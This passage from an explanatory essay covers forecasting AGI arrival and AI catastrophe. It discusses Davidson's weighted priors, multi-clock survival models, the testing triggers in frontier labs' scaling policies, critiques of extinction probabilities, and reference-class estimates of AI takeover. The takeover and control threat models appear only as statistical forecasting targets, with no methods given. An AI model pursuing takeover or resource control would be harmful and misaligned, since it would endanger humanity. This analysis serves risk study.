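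These results are consistent with the proof that relabelling an axis leaves a forecast unchanged. The statistical model uses time only to order deaths and determine who was at risk at each one, so stretching the axis has no effect. Switching from time in study to age does have an effect, because people join at different ages and the switch changes who is compared with whom. AI has only one history, in which years, record compute and data have mostly risen together, so forecasters cannot make the same comparison.

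Sperrin and Buchan (2018), in *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times*, offer a check that works even for a single history. They examined a published model that measures time from a person's first check-up. It gives a healthy 50-year-old man a 14.7% chance of a heart attack or stroke by age 75, but gives a 55-year-old man with the same risk factors a 15.9% chance. The older man could be the younger one after five healthy years, which should have lowered his chance. An AI forecaster can likewise check that, if nothing else has changed, the chance of the event by a fixed date falls with each year that passes without it.

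A forecast can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Researchers could score the other forecasts against actual costs, model performance and patient deaths. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can use past data to find errors in forecasts of one, or to calculate whether years, compute, data or capability would have predicted it best. Predicting capability well would not settle which variable best predicts catastrophe, because the danger at a given level of capability also depends on how people use AI systems and what safeguards those systems have.

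## Using several axes at once, and the case against giving a number

A forecaster who can't choose between years, research and compute can use all of them. Each axis gets its own model, and each model gets a weight for how plausible it seemed before anyone looked at the record. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts. As the record grows the weights have to change, because a model that expected AGI early has done worse than one that expected a long wait. If model i started with weight wᵢ and gave the record so far a probability Lᵢ, its new weight is

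wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

This is Bayes' theorem again, applied to the models instead of the event.

A forecaster who doesn't update the weights gets contradictory probabilities. Davidson imagines Alex, who gives equal weight to two theories about a red button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. The chance that Alex hears a sound can't exceed 50%, however many times he presses. But if he keeps the weights equal after every silent press, he gives each press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. Updating the weights reduces this to 44%.

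### A weighted average of the axes

In the central case, Davidson gives 30% each to the calendar-year, research and compute models, and 10% to AGI being impossible. Under the calendar-year model, the chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI was 299/363, or 82%. Under the research model, the same period is equivalent to about 160 typical years, so the chance was 299/459, or 65%.

The compute share covers three models. The model derived from research effort has a weight of 5% and gave the record a 61% chance. The one based on a human lifetime has a weight of 10% and gave it a 51% chance. The one based on evolution has a weight of 15% and gave it an 89% chance, because it ignores every training run below 10^21 FLOP. Together, the three models gave the record a 71% chance.

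| Model | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Training compute | 30% | 71% | 28% | 14% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the largest training run of 2036 costs $1 billion. Its weighted average is 7.4%, close to the 7.5% in Davidson's detailed results, which the summary rounds to 8%.

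Sixty-four years without AGI changed none of the weights by more than about four percentage points. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026, with Grok 4 as the largest run, gives weights of 34%, 26%, 26% and 14%. Although the largest run had grown more than a thousandfold in six years, the evidence still barely favoured any axis over the others. If compute grows fourfold a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 6.5%. Davidson had calculated that ruling out AGI until 2025 would lower the central estimate to 4.6%, but compute has since grown much faster than the central case assumed.

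Davidson's full range runs from 1% to 18%. The low case puts no weight on compute and 20% on AGI being impossible, while the high case puts 80% on research and compute together. These weights explain only part of the range, since the central versions of the models give about 4% with the low case's weights and about 9% with the high case's. The rest comes from other inputs, above all how hard AGI looked at the start and when the record begins.

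Davidson set the weights by intuition. Someone could replace his intuition with backtests on manufacturing costs or benchmark scores only if they think AGI will follow the same pattern. One academic reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question that he had seen, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors it had missed. He also pointed out that the inputs would need recalculating after each breakthrough, and that a government hostile to AI research would change the chance of success.

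*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) criticizes mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, making readers dig for them. The criticism is somewhat justified here, because Davidson lists the 15% he assigns to the evolution model in an appendix, yet it accounts for almost two-fifths of the central forecast.

### One scale made from two clocks

Averaging treats the axes as rivals, one of which is right. Progress could instead depend on several of them at once. As an idea for future work, Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in

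L^α C^(1−α)

where L is research labour, C is compute and α sets their relative importance. Someone would still have to find α, and a first-trial probability to go with it.

Engineers have the same difficulty with machines that age in more than one way. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, give the example of an aircraft, whose reliability depends on its age, flight hours and landings, and ask what makes a time scale good and how to find one. Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, had looked for a single scale that would give a simple account of failures recorded on several. Sperrin and Buchan report that Farewell and Cox applied the idea to breast cancer, comparing a woman's age with the time since her first child was born, and found that age gave the simpler account.

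A combined scale for a car might be

wear = years + k × (miles / 10,000)

If k is 2, a five-year-old car with 50,000 miles on it has a wear of 15, and so does a ten-year-old car with 25,000 miles. On this model both cars had the same chance of lasting this long, no matter when their owners drove the miles. Statisticians call such models collapsible. Duchesne reports in *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models* that they fit several kinds of data well and that researchers have used them for the lifetimes of miners exposed to asbestos dust. Duchesne and Rosenthal work out when a model of hidden wear is collapsible in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models* (2003). In their model an item fails when its wear crosses a threshold or when an accident destroys it.

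To estimate k, an engineer needs the usage history of many cars, including cars of the same age with different mileages. If every car covered 10,000 miles a year, wear would equal (1 + k) × years, and every value of k would fit the failures equally well. Sperrin and Buchan likewise point out that when two clocks advance at the same rate, the second adds no information.

We have only one history of AI, and AGI has not happened in it. Suppose AGI has a hazard of a per year plus b per order of magnitude of training compute. Since 1956 the field has gone through 70 years and 21 orders of magnitude, so the chance of no AGI so far is e^(−(70a + 21b)). This depends only on the sum 70a + 21b, so we can't estimate a and b separately. Compute has grown at very different rates since 1956, but that doesn't help, because without an event only the totals enter the formula.

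| Hazard | Chance of no AGI so far | AGI in ten years, compute growing fourfold a year | AGI in ten years, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% per year | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% per order of magnitude | 12% | 45% | 0% |
| 1.5% per year and 5% per order of magnitude | 12% | 36% | 14% |

We can't use the record to tell these theories apart, although they imply completely different effects if compute growth stopped. Narrower milestones, such as beating the world champions at chess and Go, came after different amounts of time and compute, so they might supply some of the missing data. But using them means assuming that a scale fitted to board games also works for AGI.

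### Testing after so many months or so much compute

Some decisions don't require a value for k. *Failure models indexed by two scales* (1998) mentions goods under warranty, whose failures manufacturers record by both age and use. A car warranty typically sets a limit on each and ends when the car reaches either one. AI companies wrote similar rules for when to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

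Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the interval to six months. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, but set no fixed time interval.

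How often the compute triggers would apply depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table uses the estimate that algorithms become six times more efficient each year.

| Increase in effective compute | Time needed if runs stay the same size | Time needed if runs grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 9.3 months | 4.9 months |
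| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 12 months | 6.3 months |

At either speed, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have reached their three-month limits before their fourfold and sixfold compute triggers. After Anthropic moved to a six-month limit, it would reach the compute trigger first if training runs were growing fivefold a year.

An either-or rule like this doesn't require weighting the axes or estimating the probability of catastrophe, but it does require measuring effective compute. If training runs stay the same size, effective compute quadruples in 18 months when algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and in four months when they improve 60-fold a year. Researchers have published estimates of both rates.

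By 2026 the companies had moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties testing mainly to new frontier models and to significant changes in how the company deploys them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version relies on regular tests with alert thresholds meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. In its February 2026 version, Anthropic instead promises risk reports every three to six months.

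### The missing reference class

Some critics think nobody should put a number on the risk of catastrophe, at least when advising governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers, and an astronomer can rely partly on physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past events comparable to human extinction caused by AI, and no theory from which to deduce its probability. That leaves personal judgement, which they argue governments can't use to justify costly restrictions to the public.

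The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

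Good track records on other questions would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better.

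This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 3% as a measurement. It applies less to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, for which Davidson could at least consult the histories of other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private decisions.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes despite their poor fit and offers them as a starting point for adjustment. The table shows three of the classes and the chance of human extinction each implies over 50 years of superhuman AI. The weights reflect how relevant Freitas-Groff considers each item in a class.

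| Reference class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that people feared might end humanity | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Across all the classes, the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control is much higher, between 5% and 60%, so the choice of event also affects the forecast.

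Critics often complain that this method lets each side pick the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least reveals which ones a high or low estimate depends on. The table supports this, since someone who puts the risk at 5% has to rely on what humans did to other animals or on feared inventions, and can then defend that comparison openly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with animals because, they argue, it provides no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

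Estimates from the reference classes also depend, again, on what counts as one trial. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a chance of harm of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. Counting seven broad categories of invention gives about 6%, and counting 80 individual inventions gives 0.6%, although both counts could describe the same history.

### When rival theories expect the same quiet years

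An online essay from 2026 objects to such probabilities on different grounds, which would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Evidence brings people's views closer only if their theories predict different observations. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone once it exists under one theory and a 1% chance under another, and both theories predict no catastrophe before then. Both gave a 100% probability to there being no catastrophe so far, so the odds between them don't change, however many years pass without one before AGI.

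The essay adds that new evidence can widen disagreement. If an AI model finds many unknown software flaws, for example, one camp might see a dangerous weapon and the other a way to repair software before criminals attack it. Some definitions of catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, also cannot be confirmed by any finite stretch of history, because a recovery might still come later.

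The claim about quiet years holds for the two theories above, but not for every pair. Quiet years do count a little against a theory with a steady annual risk.

In reply to the essay, a commenter described a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to predict what would happen, without any record of impacts. The commenter thought that ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics could likewise settle the argument about AI. The essay's author answered that everyone agrees on how meteors behave, but the dispute about AI is over the mechanism itself.

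Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism. Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model would give dangerous answers, without waiting for anyone to act on one. Researchers can use experiments like this to distinguish between theories that agree about the past but predict different experimental results.

### Near misses and agreed warning signs

Near misses can also be much more informative than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose one theory gives a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and predicts ten near misses per catastrophe, while a rival predicts neither. If both theories start at 50% probability, ten years without a catastrophe lower the first theory's probability only to 47.5%, but ten years without a catastrophe or a near miss lower it to 25%. Now suppose the rival instead predicts both at a tenth of the first theory's rate. Two near misses and no catastrophe in ten years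 would then favour the first theory by almost 40 to 1.

These figures depend on knowing how many near misses to expect per catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. Freitas-Groff similarly extrapolates from critical incidents involving existing AI systems to estimate the chance that one would kill eight billion people, but calls the result tenuous and the fit poor. A near miss could also be evidence either that the danger is real or that the safeguards work.

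The 2026 essay therefore recommends agreeing in advance on precursors, earlier events that supporters of rival theories would interpret the same way. Davidson similarly suggests changing the question. A large colony on Mars, for example, would need years of visible preparation, so it makes more sense to forecast when those preparations will appear than when the colony will. The companies' tests for dangerous capabilities could serve as precursors if both camps said beforehand what a given result would mean.

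### Deciding without a single number

The reviewer who would not bet on Davidson's conclusions also objected to merging several models into one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. He would keep the models separate, give each a weight, and choose the action with the smallest weighted regret in the worst case, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

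The published reply to this review gives an example. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four models say that AGI is far away, one says that it is near, and all five have equal weight. On average, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so a forecaster who merges the models should not invest. But investing when AGI is far away loses 1 relative to the better choice, while not investing when it is near loses 2. Under the reviewer's rule, the forecaster should therefore invest.

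The rule lets people act without agreeing on a date for AGI, but its result still depends on the weights given to the models. If the model that predicts AGI soon had less than half the weight of each of the others, the regret of 2 under that model would count for less than the regret of 1 under each of the others, and the rule would favor not investing.
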